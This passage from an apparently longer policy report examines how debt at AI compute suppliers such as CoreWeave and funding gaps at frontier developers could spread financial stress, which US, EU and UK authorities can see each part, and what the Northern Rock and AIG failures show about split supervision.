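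In the third quarter CoreWeave paid $846 million in interest, about four times its operating income of $207 million, and lost $709 million. Operating income counts the chips' loss of value as a cost. Without that cost and some others, CoreWeave earned about $2.3 billion, comfortably more than the interest. So it can pay its lenders for now, but its chips go out of date, and it needs new money to buy more.

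The frontier developers OpenAI and Meta have a direct interest in what happens to CoreWeave. The Daily Upside puts OpenAI's commitments to the company at around $22 billion and Meta's at $35 billion, and adds that CoreWeave reportedly also has major deals with Microsoft and Anthropic.

CoreWeave sold bonds earlier in the year at interest rates just under 10 per cent. By mid-October the prices of some of them had fallen far enough that they yielded 15 to 16 per cent. On 25 November the yield on a bond due in 2031 reached 18 per cent, according to The Business Times' *CoreWeave's banks to sell US$4.5 billion Meta-tied loan next week*.

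The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt also rose. Investors insure it with credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if the borrower defaults. Dealers trade these swaps privately, so data vendors quote different prices. ABC Money lists prices for 15 October ranging from 1,038 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) to almost 1,195. UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%* reports a price of 1,289 on 5 November, and the German article *KI-Schulden* (2026) reports 1,314 on 25 November. At 1,314 basis points, insuring $1 million of the debt cost $131,400 a year.

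In a memo responding to the October alarm, Intrator suggested that the market might be misunderstanding a new kind of technology company and said that CoreWeave's order backlog more than covered all its debts, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave CDS spreads exceeded 1,000 bps*. Deutsche Bank estimated that about two-thirds of the backlog came from customers with investment-grade credit ratings, such as Microsoft and Meta. The backlog had grown to $132.5 billion by the end of September.

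CoreWeave's backlog is reasonable evidence of demand for its services, but it is less reassuring about the company's debt. The backlog is revenue that will arrive over several years if CoreWeave delivers, and some of it has to pay for electricity, staff and buildings before lenders receive anything. The finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said in November that CoreWeave did not intend to sell more unsecured debt from the parent company through 2027 "at current yields".

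CoreWeave has since borrowed at a lower rate. In early December it sold a $4.35 billion loan and received orders for more than $10 billion, according to UDN's *需求強！CoreWeave籌43.5億美元、認購金額破百億 成功壓低借款成本*. A separate subsidiary owes the debt, which is secured by the chips that CoreWeave will use to serve Meta. Lenders had initially discussed a yield of 7 to 7.5 per cent, less than half the yield on CoreWeave's own bonds. Those due in 2032 recovered to 79.25 cents on the dollar from a low of 71.75 the week before. The cost of default insurance fell by more than two percentage points that week but was still over twice its June level.

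The loan shows that lenders trust Meta, but it is weaker evidence of whether they would finance chips for a developer that is losing money. According to Cape Fear Advisors, an earlier loan let CoreWeave borrow 90 per cent against Microsoft's contracts but only 75 per cent against OpenAI's. A neocloud under pressure might therefore find it easiest to finish Meta's data centres first and leave the developers waiting. This is an inference, and no developer is known to have lost capacity because of CoreWeave's debts. CoreWeave added more than 200 megawatts in the third quarter.

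### Why an implied default probability is not a forecast

Headlines in October and November gave CoreWeave a 60 or 70 per cent chance of defaulting within five years. Analysts derived those figures from the swap price, roughly as follows:

1. They assume that lenders would recover 40 cents on the dollar after a default, a common convention. The seller of the insurance would then pay out 60 cents for each dollar it insures.
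2. At 1,314 basis points, the seller collects 13.14 cents a year. It breaks even if the chance of default is 13.14 divided by 60, or about 22 per cent a year.
3. The chance of surviving five such years is 0.78 to the fifth power, about 29 per cent. That leaves a 71 per cent chance of default.

This simplified sum comes close to the published figures for 25 November, which were 68 per cent in *KI-Schulden* and more than 70 per cent in The Business Times.

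The implied chance of default depends heavily on the assumptions. If lenders recovered only 20 cents instead of 40, the same price would imply a chance of about 59 per cent. Sellers also want to do better than break even, because CoreWeave would be most likely to default when their other investments were doing badly. If a third of the price were payment for taking that risk, and lenders recovered 40 cents, the implied chance would be about 55 per cent. *KI-Schulden* adds that few people trade these swaps, so a handful of deals can move the price.

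In late November, traders on Polymarket put the chance of a CoreWeave bankruptcy by 2029 at 28 per cent, while credit default swaps implied a five-year default risk of nearly 60 per cent, according to Protos' *Bond traders predicted CoreWeave crash a month early* (2026). The two figures cover different periods and different events, since a company can miss a payment without going bankrupt. Neither is a reliable estimate of how likely CoreWeave is to fail.

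High borrowing costs can hurt a supplier even if it never defaults. CoreWeave stopped selling unsecured debt in response to high yields, and a neocloud with fewer ways to borrow has to build more slowly or ask its customers for more money.

### From a failing developer to its suppliers and their lenders

The damage can also start with the developer. If the invented developer runs out of cash in its fifth month, its suppliers lose $6.9 billion of monthly payments. Suppliers with debts have to find another tenant or pay their lenders from their own cash. If a chip company or hyperscaler has guaranteed the rent or debt, it has to cover part of the loss.

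CoreWeave pledges particular customers' contracts as collateral for each large loan, and the lenders have first claim on the cash those customers pay. OpenAI appears in what Cape Fear Advisors calls the "cash trap" of one loan. Such clauses generally keep cash in the borrowing subsidiary for the lenders when something goes wrong, so the parent can't spend it. This protects the lenders but could leave the parent short of cash just as it loses a customer.

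A developer can also cause losses without failing, by not renewing its contracts. According to *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), CoreWeave closed a $2.6 billion loan in August that runs for about five years, while customer contracts average about three. After the contracts end, CoreWeave will have to rent out ageing chips at whatever price it can get.

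Share prices react long before any default. On 4 December, AI shares fell worldwide on news that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stuck at $50 billion, about 20 per cent below its internal target. OpenAI's backer SoftBank fell by as much as 10 per cent and the memory-chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix by more than 6 per cent, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*. The German article *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031* reports that CoreWeave lost nearly 8 per cent. AI shares had also dropped in October on a report that OpenAI's revenue was much lower than investors believed (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*).

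OpenAI was still paying its bills on both occasions. It was also trying to raise $20 billion from investors, down from the $30 billion or more it had sought earlier. Weaker suppliers can in turn make OpenAI's position harder. SoftBank owns the company that is building OpenAI's Ohio site, and insuring SoftBank's debt cost about 5 per cent a year in late November.

Banks are also exposed, though less directly. The largest US bank holding companies had close to $1 trillion of exposure to large technology firms, data-centre developers, computing finance vehicles and utilities, according to the Federal Reserve's November report, which Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) summarises. Exposure is the amount a bank has at stake. Most of it would survive the failure of a single developer, and the total includes utilities with many other customers. Still, a bank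 supervisor adding up loans to technology firms could easily miss that several borrowers depend on rent from the same developer.

### The Bank of England's scenario and its later warnings

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) estimates how an AI slump would affect the UK economy. In its scenario, investors lose faith in AI's productivity and profits, starting in the United States. US shares fall 45 per cent over six quarters, and corporate credit spreads (the extra interest that companies pay compared with governments) rise by 350 basis points. UK output falls by 2.2 per cent. More expensive credit causes about half of that fall, and lower share prices cause about 36 per cent of it.

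The Bank concluded that UK banks could withstand this. It compared the economic damage with that in stress tests from 2024 and 2025, which had been at least as severe and which the banks had passed. It did not run a new test of each bank. The scenario assumed that the markets for US and UK government bonds would keep working well, and the Bank acknowledged that the consequences could have been more serious if those markets had come under pressure.

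In July the Bank was also reassured that AI companies had borrowed little up to the start of the year, but it warned that this was changing quickly. The five big hyperscalers owed 3 per cent of outstanding investment-grade corporate debt in the United States at the end of 2025, but had issued more than 15 per cent of the new debt by early May. Among riskier borrowers, AI companies accounted for 41 per cent of new US high-yield bonds, excluding refinancing. The Bank also worried that most AI debt so far had funded data-centre buildings with loans of more than ten years, because a building that can't support the latest chips may lose its value well before the loan is due.

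By November much of that borrowing had taken place. The Bank of England expected the hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, more than twice the 2025 total, according to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*. It thought AI borrowing might be large enough to push up interest rates for governments, households and other companies. It also warned that outsiders find it hard to judge whether hyperscalers could meet the commitments they keep off their balance sheets, such as leases and guarantees.

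The November report also made the July scenario's assumption that government bond and other markets would keep working look less secure. Some hedge funds had reduced their borrowing as AI shares fell, which made the price swings larger. The Bank said a more severe shock could force investors to sell other assets, including government bonds, to cover their losses, which would put pressure on those markets.

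Sözcü's *İngiltere Merkez Bankası'ndan piyasalara uyarı geldi* (2026) reports that the Bank still judged UK banks to be well capitalised and highly liquid, and reduced their capital requirements. But Katharine Braddick, the deputy governor responsible for bank supervision, called resilience to a change of mood about AI "a very live part of our supervision", Milliken and Seers report. The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) reports that the European Central Bank reached a similar view of euro-area banks but thought other financial firms were more vulnerable.

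All of these exercises cover what AI could do to the financial system. The Bank's scenario does not estimate how long OpenAI or Anthropic could operate if credit spreads rose by 350 basis points. Such an estimate would require details of their cash and contracts that a bank supervisor does not routinely receive.

### Does money trouble weaken safety work?

Trouble at a supplier or lender could plausibly lead a developer to cut safety work. The reporting on OpenAI and CoreWeave documents financial pressure, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has shortened its tests or moved staff away from safety. OpenAI has about $750 billion of computing commitments by the end of the decade and loses far more money than Anthropic, and its investors have recently grown more worried about its finances. It is also preparing new models for markets such as cybersecurity. Because OpenAI has over $130 billion, its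 case is weak evidence of what a developer would do if it ran out of money.

This inference is based on the choices a developer would face. The hypothetical developer can more than double its remaining time by cutting research instead of replacing its lost compute. Those cuts could include safety research, which also needs chips and may bring in no revenue that month. Managers might also release a model early to bring in sales or persuade hesitant investors. A long pause would be especially hard to accept with rent still due.

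But money trouble could reduce some dangers. A developer with less compute might postpone training its most capable model, which would give its safety researchers more time with the current ones. It might also protect its testing budget because an accident would drive away its remaining customers and investors. A well-funded developer, meanwhile, can rush a release to beat a competitor.

To find out whether a shortage of compute or money reduces a developer's safety work, investigators would need to know how much compute and staff time the developer gave to safety before and after the shortage, and whether it shortened its testing. They would also need its cash forecasts for the same months, to tell a cut forced by lack of money from one that managers would have made anyway.

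## Which authorities can see and act on which part today?

No authority appears to receive both a developer's safety records and its cash forecasts. Several kinds of authority have legal powers over part of a developer or over the firms behind it, and most can demand a lot of information on the subject they cover. The table gives the main US, EU and British examples as of December 2026. Its last column lists what each authority does not routinely see, though many could find out more by opening an investigation.

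| Authority | What it may demand | What it may order | What it does not routinely see |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Technical documents, access to models, and other information needed to check compliance with the AI Act | Safety measures, limits on a model's sale, or its withdrawal; the European Commission can impose fines | Cash, debts, compute contracts |
| California's emergency services office and attorney general | Incident reports and summaries of risks from models used internally | Financial penalties, through the courts | Cash, debts, compute contracts |
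| New York's AI office, from January 2027 | Registration and incident reports | Financial penalties, through the courts | Cash, debts, compute contracts |
| Securities regulators | Audited accounts, important contracts and business risks, from companies that sell shares to the public | Corrections, penalties, or a halt to a share sale | Most private companies' finances; safety records that don't matter to investors |
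| Competition authorities | Contracts and internal documents | Changes to unlawful conduct; they can also try to block mergers | A developer's current cash; model tests |
| Bank supervisors | Nearly anything from a bank they oversee, including loan files | More capital, better risk management | Loans by private funds; the developer's own accounts |
| Macroprudential bodies | Data on markets and groups of lenders, some of it given voluntarily | Extra capital across the banking system; recommendations to other regulators | How long any one developer can pay its bills |
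| Export-control offices | Details of chips or software, buyers, destinations and uses | Refusal or withdrawal of a licence | Who financed the chips; most domestic deals |

### What the AI laws require

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. They must also state in their technical documents how much computing power and energy went into training, but they don't have to state who supplied the computing power, what it cost or how long they can keep paying for it.

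The AI Office can ask for more, but only for what it needs to check compliance with the Act. A compute contract might qualify if a developer claimed that a shortage of chips had prevented a safety test. The Office would find it much harder to justify requesting the same contract to find out whether the developer could stay in business for the next few months.

Europe's voluntary code of practice comes closest to a financial duty. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to give the people responsible for managing severe risks enough staff, money and computing power. An official checking that promise could reasonably ask whether a developer had cut the safety team's budget. But the promise does not cover the whole firm's finances, and a developer could fund the team generously and still run out of cash.

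California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework and explain any important change to it within 30 days. They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Serious safety incidents must be reported within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

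The revenue threshold determines which developers the heavier duties cover, but the Act doesn't require developers to disclose cash or compute contracts, or to plan for keeping a model available if a supplier fails.

New York's RAISE Act has similar aims and takes effect on 1 January 2027, though developers have had to register since November. They will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. The Act also creates an AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises New York's banks and insurers, so the office will have colleagues who know how to read a troubled company's accounts. However, the Act itself does not require the office to check whether a developer can pay its debts, or empower it to make a developer hold more cash. Illinois has also legislated on frontier AI, but readers would need to confirm separately the law's status and whether its duties fill this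 gap.

These omissions are understandable because legislators wrote the laws to deal with dangerous models. An outage could count as a serious incident under the EU's definition if it seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. But by then the service would already have failed, and the Office would have no power to order a data-centre company to turn the machines back on.

### What securities filings reveal

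Securities regulators receive the fullest financial information, and the public can read most of it. Anthropic's 335-page prospectus showed an operating profit of close to $1 billion for April to June 2026 but an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. The prospectus also showed that Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic's compute, resell its Claude models and compete with it.

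Interpreting the figures still takes expertise. Of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss for the half-year, $72.4 billion came from revaluing loans that investors can swap for shares, and similar instruments. The loss grew mainly because Anthropic had become more valuable. A safety official who saw only the net loss could wrongly conclude that the company was close to collapse and raise the alarm.

A prospectus also goes out of date quickly. Tom's Hardware calculated that Anthropic's five largest stated compute deals would eventually cost more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue. If the third-quarter revenue that thezvi reports is annualized instead, they would cost about one and a half times as much as that revenue. The prospectus came out 26 days after the third quarter ended and did not include that quarter's full results.

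Securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, which includes some safety information. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's filing has over 90 pages of risk factors and cites the recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of unintended results from autonomous AI. Thezvi thinks the filing plays down the danger and treats keeping models under control as a fairly ordinary problem. The filing also leaves out some facts a supervisor would want. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic treats its compute as one pool and doesn't disclose how it divides that pool between paying customers and its own research. Outsiders therefore can't use the filing to tell whether a shortage has reduced the compute available for safety research.

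The filing gives more detail about who controls the company. Thezvi reads it as letting the founders run Anthropic indefinitely through a special class of share. The founders and employees together could overrule the Long Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission. A supervisor that wants a developer to change course would need to know who can make that decision.

OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027, so its accounts are not public. It has confidentially filed draft papers with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose officials can presumably read figures that no AI regulator receives. They review such papers to check that investors will get proper disclosure. The SEC can delay a share sale until a company corrects a misleading statement about its compute costs, but it can't forbid the company from taking a large risk, such as signing an expensive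 lease, if the company describes that risk properly.

### Competition and export-control powers

Competition authorities can see some of the private contracts behind these filings. The FTC did so in its inquiry into cloud partnerships, but took about a year to produce a report. Such an inquiry can help explain how a dependency works, but it is too slow to identify a payment due within days.

A competition authority could become much more important during a rescue. If a hyperscaler offered to buy a failing neocloud or developer, US law would normally require both sides to notify the authorities and wait 30 days before completing a large deal. Officials can shorten the wait, but they might also object to a cloud company buying a rival. A long review could prevent the rescue of a developer with only a few months of cash.

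Export-control officials may know which chips a company wants to ship, who will receive them and what the buyer plans to do with them. Unlike most safety regulators, they can also block a transaction. Anthropic temporarily withdrew two models in June because of export controls.

These powers could affect lenders too. If a neocloud defaulted, its lenders might find the best price for its chips abroad, but selling them there might require an export licence. A refusal would leave the lenders with fewer buyers and probably a lower price. This example is hypothetical, and there is no known case of it happening to an AI lender. The official deciding on the licence would be considering national security, and probably wouldn't know that a refusal would make a bank's loan riskier.

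### What bank supervisors see and miss

A bank supervisor can ask a bank for details of its loans to data-centre companies, the contracts supporting those loans and its estimate of the losses if a tenant left. If the bank manages the risk badly, the supervisor can make it hold more capital. Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, told MPs in July that supervisors do impose these extra requirements, including on banks with large concentrations of risk (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

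Much of the money for AI now comes from sources other than banks. The Bank of England cites an OECD estimate that AI investment accounted for 34 per cent of private credit in 2025, up from 9 per cent in 2024. Some of the borrowing is also off balance sheet, in separate companies each created for a single project.

A bank can lose track of how much of its lending depends on one AI developer. Suppose it lends $3 billion to a data-centre company whose only tenant is Developer D, $2 billion to a private fund that used the money to buy chips for D, and $1 billion to a power company building a plant for D's data centre. The bank might record only the first loan as AI lending and file the others under investment funds and utilities. If D stopped paying, all $6 billion could be at some risk, although the fund and the power company might have other income to repay their loans.

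The Bank of England said in July that financial firms may find it difficult to know the full extent of their direct and indirect exposure to AI companies, because the companies use many sources of funding and vary in how much they disclose about them. If a lender doesn't know its total exposure, its supervisor can't find it out just by asking the lender.

British officials have been trying to get better data on private credit and other lending outside banks. In 2023 Randall Kroszner, who sits on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told MPs that this data was "just not there". This July he described the Bank's current exercise, which tests how stress might spread through private markets, as an important first step, but said the Bank still didn't have all the data. Every major firm had agreed to take part, but participation is voluntary and many of the firms have their headquarters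 abroad.

Another member, Stephen Blyth, said it was still an open question whether people understood the links between private credit and other markets. He pointed to the bankruptcies of First Brands, a car-parts maker, and Tricolor, a lender to car buyers, which had left some banks with unexpected losses. Neither was an AI company, but their bankruptcies are good evidence that a bank can misjudge risks that reach it through other lenders.

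Bank supervisors can still contribute a good deal. Kroszner told the committee that the risks ultimately come back to bank balance sheets, and his colleague Nathanaël Benjamin said banks were by far the main providers of borrowed money to non-bank lenders. A supervisor can therefore require banks to find out what their fund clients have bought. This works best before a crisis, because a fund under pressure has a strong incentive to delay its answers.

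### The view of the whole system

Macroprudential bodies collect information from across markets, so they are better placed to spot when many lenders are exposed to the same risk. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue around 8 per cent of all investment-grade corporate bonds in 2026, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that circular financing makes the underlying demand for AI hard to gauge.

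Tracing a debt to the developer that relies on it is harder. In November SpaceX raised $32 billion of debt to pay for access to chips, a deal Business Standard cites as an example of off-balance-sheet borrowing. Anthropic rents a very large amount of compute from SpaceX's AI arm, but Business Standard doesn't link the debt to Anthropic's chips. A macroprudential official could count the debt without knowing whether it affected a particular developer.

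The Financial Policy Committee's new framework for monitoring AI tracks four factors: companies' ability to build infrastructure, the supply of finance, what AI systems can do, and how quickly people adopt them. These are sensible measures of whether the AI boom as a whole is in trouble, but they would not show a single developer's new commitment to a supplier, such as a promised $6 billion deposit.

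The committee's powers are also aimed at the financial system. It can require banks to hold more capital and can make recommendations to other regulators. It has told firms to understand the size and concentration of their exposures. That could help banks survive a developer's failure, but it wouldn't directly give the developer's customers another way to reach the models they use.

### Why the US stability council probably can't designate a developer

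In the United States, the Financial Stability Oversight Council can, in principle, bring a non-bank financial company under much closer supervision by designating it as important to the stability of the financial system. The Federal Reserve then supervises the company. The Treasury secretary chairs the council, and most of its members are financial regulators.

The Dodd-Frank Act, which created the Council in 2010, limits this power to companies "predominantly engaged in financial activities". A company qualifies if at least 85 per cent of its annual revenue or of its assets comes from or relates to such activities, which include lending, insurance and some kinds of leasing. Selling access to an AI model or renting out servers for customers to run software on would not normally count.

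Suppose a developer earns $60 billion a year from AI customers and $5 billion in interest on its cash. Even if all the interest counted as financial revenue, it would be less than 8 per cent of the total. A cloud company with $400 billion in revenue would need to earn $340 billion of it from finance, and a few large loans or guarantees to AI companies would bring in far less than that.

The asset test is slightly less clear-cut, because Anthropic holds $131 billion in cash and the Council might argue that this makes most of its assets financial. But Anthropic raised the money to buy compute and train models, and treating an ordinary company's savings as a financial business would be a strained reading of the Act. Anthropic could also challenge such a decision in court. The Act has a provision for companies that organize themselves to avoid supervision, but depending on outside lenders is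 not evidence of evasion.

Even financial companies have been difficult to keep under this regime. The Congressional Research Service's *“Too Big to Fail” Financial Institutions* (2024) lists only four designations: the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife, and the lender GE Capital. A court overturned MetLife's designation in March 2016, about 15 months after the Council made it. The Council had released the other three companies by October 2018 and had designated no others by September 2024. The Federal Reserve never completed the special requirements it had planned for these companies, amid criticism that bank rules did not suit other kinds of business. Writing suitable rules for an AI developer would be even harder.

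Some companies that supply the developers with compute or capital could fit the legal test better. AI XPV, created to borrow $34.5 billion and lease chips to Anthropic, does something that resembles finance, though whether its lease counts would depend on the terms. An investment firm that lends through private credit funds may also qualify. The Council would then have to show that the company's distress or activities could threaten US financial stability, and a single chip-leasing vehicle might well be too small to pose that threat.

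The Council can still act without designating anyone. It can report to Congress, ask for new legislation and recommend tougher standards to the agencies that regulate financial firms. If it recommended limits on how much a bank could lend against one developer's rent, the bank regulators would have to adopt the standard or explain in writing why they hadn't. The Office of Financial Research, which supports the Council, can also require data from financial companies. These powers could produce a much better map of the lenders, but they would not let the Council inspect a developer or tell a cloud company to keep serving it. (Separate regimes for critical suppliers can reach some cloud companies, for different reasons.)

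### The White House accord and the evaluator pledges

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, so companies are not legally required to follow it.

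The accord's signatories include Google, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX), which all supply Anthropic with compute or chips, but not Amazon, Microsoft or the lenders. The reported terms cover how each company controls its AI. They don't include a promise to keep supplying a struggling customer or to disclose guarantees and leases. An auditor of AI controls would also have no obvious reason to check whether a developer had enough cash.

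Anthropic and OpenAI have separately promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic repeats its commitment in its prospectus, according to thezvi, but says any slowing of AI development would have to be industry-wide. Evaluators who spend months with the engineers could notice that a safety experiment had lost its chips or that managers had shortened a test. This would be valuable evidence of whether financial trouble was affecting safety, and bank supervisors are unlikely to get it.

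The pledges, as announced, do not give evaluators a role in checking debts, supplier contracts or investors' promises. An evaluator might hear that "compute is tight this month" but be unable to tell whether the cause is a temporary chip shortage or an unpaid bill. The developer could also agree to share its cash forecasts, but the evaluator would still have no power to make a lender wait for repayment.

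### Who would have noticed the invented developer's trouble?

The hypothetical developer in the previous section had enough money for 14.7 months, but only 4.1 months once a neocloud had failed, another supplier had demanded a deposit and investors had decided to wait. This section assumes that the developer is a privately owned American company that sells its models in the EU, California and New York. It also assumes that the neocloud is publicly traded and had borrowed from both banks and private funds, and that all three events happen in the first week of a quarter.

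| Event | Who would probably notice | When |
|---|---|---|
| The neocloud misses a loan payment | Supervisors of the banks that lent to it, then the SEC and the public | Within days for a large loan |
| Replacement compute costs 50 per cent more | No authority | Perhaps never, while the developer stays private |
| Revenue falls by 10 per cent | No authority, though customers might complain about the service | Within days for the complaints |
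| Another supplier demands $6 billion | No authority | Perhaps in the supplier's later accounts, without the developer's name |
| Investors postpone $20 billion | No authority, unless somebody tells a reporter | Unpredictable |

Bank supervisors get the earliest warning, and they might learn more than the neocloud's name. A bank that lent against the developer's rent payments probably has a copy of the contract, so an examiner who read the loan file could work out that the developer had just lost its machines. But the examiner would mainly be concerned with the bank's loss, and the law might prevent them from telling an AI regulator.

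If the neocloud's lenders demanded early repayment of a debt large enough to matter to investors, it would have to publish a notice within four business days. Macroprudential officials would see the price of its bonds fall at about the same time. They could start asking banks about similar loans, but neither the notice nor the bond price would show that the developer had 4.1 months left.

California might not notice anything until the developer had begun making cuts. If managers changed the safety framework to allow shorter tests, they would have to publish the change and their reasons within 30 days. If they kept the framework but moved researchers to a product that could bring in money quickly, the state's next risk summary might not mention it. The EU AI Office could ask about a missing test, but probably wouldn't know that the developer had started looking for cheaper data centres. An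 embedded evaluator would be more likely to notice either change.

Competition officials would probably hear about the crisis when a buyer appeared. Export-control officials might hear about it when the neocloud's lenders tried to sell its chips abroad. Both could learn of it late, and their decisions would affect how much money was left.

A public listing would help to a limited extent. The developer would have to announce some events quickly, such as the end of an important contract, but not necessarily that investors were hesitating. Its full accounts would normally follow about 40 days after the quarter ended, or roughly 131 days after the trouble began. If its money lasted 4.1 months, it would run out after about 125 days, before those accounts appeared.

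Earlier accounts might have contained a warning. Under US accounting rules, managers must consider whether a company can meet its obligations for a year after it issues its accounts, and they normally can't count money that investors haven't committed. Before the neocloud failed, the developer had $24 billion without the expected $20 billion and was losing $3 billion a month, so it had enough cash for eight months. If the developer had been listed and the investors' promise was not binding, its accounts should probably have disclosed substantial doubt about its survival while everything still seemed to be going well.

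## What happened in finance when supervision and emergency lending were split?

In 2007 and 2008, central banks in Britain and the United States made emergency loans to large firms that other authorities supervised. In 2022, the Bank of England intervened in a market to stop forced sales by funds it did not supervise. Economists still disagree about whether one authority should both supervise and lend. These three cases are unusually well documented, partly because legislators demanded to know who had been responsible.

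### Northern Rock, 2007

Northern Rock was Britain's fifth-largest mortgage lender. Its savers' deposits were too small to fund its rapid growth, so it borrowed from other financial firms and sold many of its mortgages to investors. In August 2007, banks worried about bad debts in the American mortgage market began lending less to each other, and Northern Rock struggled to replace its own loans as they fell due.

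The Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised Northern Rock. The Bank of England could lend to it, but the Treasury had to authorise any rescue that used public funds. The three, known as the Tripartite authorities, had set out their roles in a memorandum of understanding, most recently in 2006.

The FSA had the best access to Northern Rock but used it poorly. Eighteen months before the crisis, an FSA review panel decided that the bank merited the lightest supervision and extended the gap between major reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*. The FSA's internal auditors later found that supervisors had paid too little attention to the bank's business model as markets worsened. *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms* reports that key meetings went unrecorded and that there were too few staff.

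The FSA told the Bank and the Treasury about Northern Rock's difficulties in mid-August, about a month before the run. All three authorities had known for years, from crisis exercises that began in 2004, that they still had to work out how to handle an insolvent firm whose failure could harm others, and who would do it. According to the National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009), the Treasury did not treat this work as a priority while the economy was doing well.

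By Monday 10 September it was clear that Northern Rock needed an emergency loan. *Lessons from the Northern Rock Episode*, by Mayes and Wood, explains that the authorities planned to announce the loan a week later, but the market found out by Thursday. The BBC broke the story at 8.30 that evening. Officials finished the terms in the early hours of Friday and announced them at 7 am, after savers had already heard that their bank was in trouble without being told why they should stay calm.

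Savers withdrew £4.6 billion over the next few days, about a fifth of the bank's retail deposits. Those with large savings had good reason not to wait, because the insurance scheme covered only the first £2,000 in full and 90 per cent of the next £33,000. On Monday 17 September the Treasury promised to guarantee deposits, which it had not originally planned to do. The queues then disappeared, but savers withdrew another £4.4 billion by the end of the month.

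The Treasury could not easily let the bank fail. Ordinary insolvency would have frozen people's savings for months and, on the Treasury's estimate, might have cost taxpayers between £2 billion and £10 billion. Officials also considered winding the bank down, but the bank closed accounts by hand, so repaying everyone would have taken up to 12 weeks, with errors in about a quarter of cases. The Treasury eventually guaranteed as much as £51 billion of the bank's liabilities and nationalised the bank in February 2008.

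While receiving emergency support, Northern Rock continued to offer mortgages worth up to 125 per cent of a home's value. It lent over £1.8 billion of them in that period, though about £1 billion of that honoured earlier commitments. The Bank's loan terms gave it wide rights to information, but the Treasury did not commission its own checks on the quality of the mortgages. It relied on the lender and the supervisor, and neither was responsible for judging the risk to taxpayers. The National Audit Office told the Treasury to assess that risk separately in future.

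### The argument over who was in charge

*The Run on the Rock*, the House of Commons Treasury Committee's Fifth Report, published in January 2008, put most of the blame on Northern Rock's directors. It also concluded that the FSA had "systematically failed" in its duty. When MPs asked Mervyn King, governor of the Bank of England, who had been in charge, he asked them to define "in charge". The report concluded that the Tripartite arrangements lacked a clear leadership structure.

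The Bank had been slow to see the problem. On 12 September 2007, two days before the queues formed, its minutes recorded that the executive believed recent events had "proven the sense and strength of the tripartite framework". King soon told the Bank's governing body that the arrangements were not workable enough, according to the Chartered Management Institute's *BoE management was ill prepared for economic crisis, minutes show*.

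Despite its criticism, the Treasury Committee did not want to dismantle the Tripartite system. It wanted one authority to have new powers over failing banks, and it wanted that authority to be separate from the FSA because it saw value in "creative tension" between regulators. A second authority might notice what a complacent supervisor had missed, or press it to act.

Parliament created a special resolution regime for banks in 2009, but only the FSA could trigger it. Professional Adviser's *King wants ability to trigger failing bank regime* reports that the Bank of England could only recommend doing so, and that its governor, Mervyn King, wanted the power himself. When the Treasury then proposed reforming the Tripartite's standing committee, the Treasury Committee's *Banking Crisis* called the changes "largely cosmetic". The Treasury Committee's chairman, John McFall, said there must be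 no ambiguity over who was in charge, according to MPA's *Treasury calls for clearer responsibilities*.

The Financial Services Act 2012 abolished the Financial Services Authority and, from April 2013, moved bank supervision into the Bank of England's group through a new Prudential Regulation Authority. A separate Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) took over policing how firms treat customers and behave in markets. The Bank now supervises banks, lends to them and manages their failure. The Treasury still controls public money and can direct the Bank in a crisis that puts that money at risk.

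The reform left responsibilities split among the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury. MPs were still complaining about this in 2015, and they wanted all three to take part in crisis "war games", according to UK Parliament's *Treasury has not learned a key lesson of 2007 crash*.

### AIG, 2008

American International Group (AIG) was the world's largest insurance organisation, with over $1 trillion in assets and 76 million customers. A comparatively small subsidiary, AIG Financial Products, had sold credit default swaps, which insured buyers against defaults on securities backed by American mortgages. As the securities lost value in 2008, the buyers demanded cash collateral from AIG, and each cut to its credit rating entitled them to more.

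State regulators supervised AIG's American insurance companies. Insurance Journal (2011) reports that the law barred them from regulating AIG's swaps, even though the swaps resembled insurance. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a federal agency that normally dealt with savings banks, was responsible for the whole group because AIG owned one. The Federal Reserve did not supervise any part of AIG, but it could make an emergency loan large enough to matter.

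The OTS had sought this responsibility and spent years persuading the European Union that it could oversee the whole group, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *September 2008*, a chapter of the official US report on the crisis. Yet one of the agency's regional directors thought its main purpose was to protect the savings bank. Its former director, John Reich, said he was never sure what authority it had over AIG Financial Products. He admitted that in September 2008 he had "no clue" how large AIG's swap liability was.

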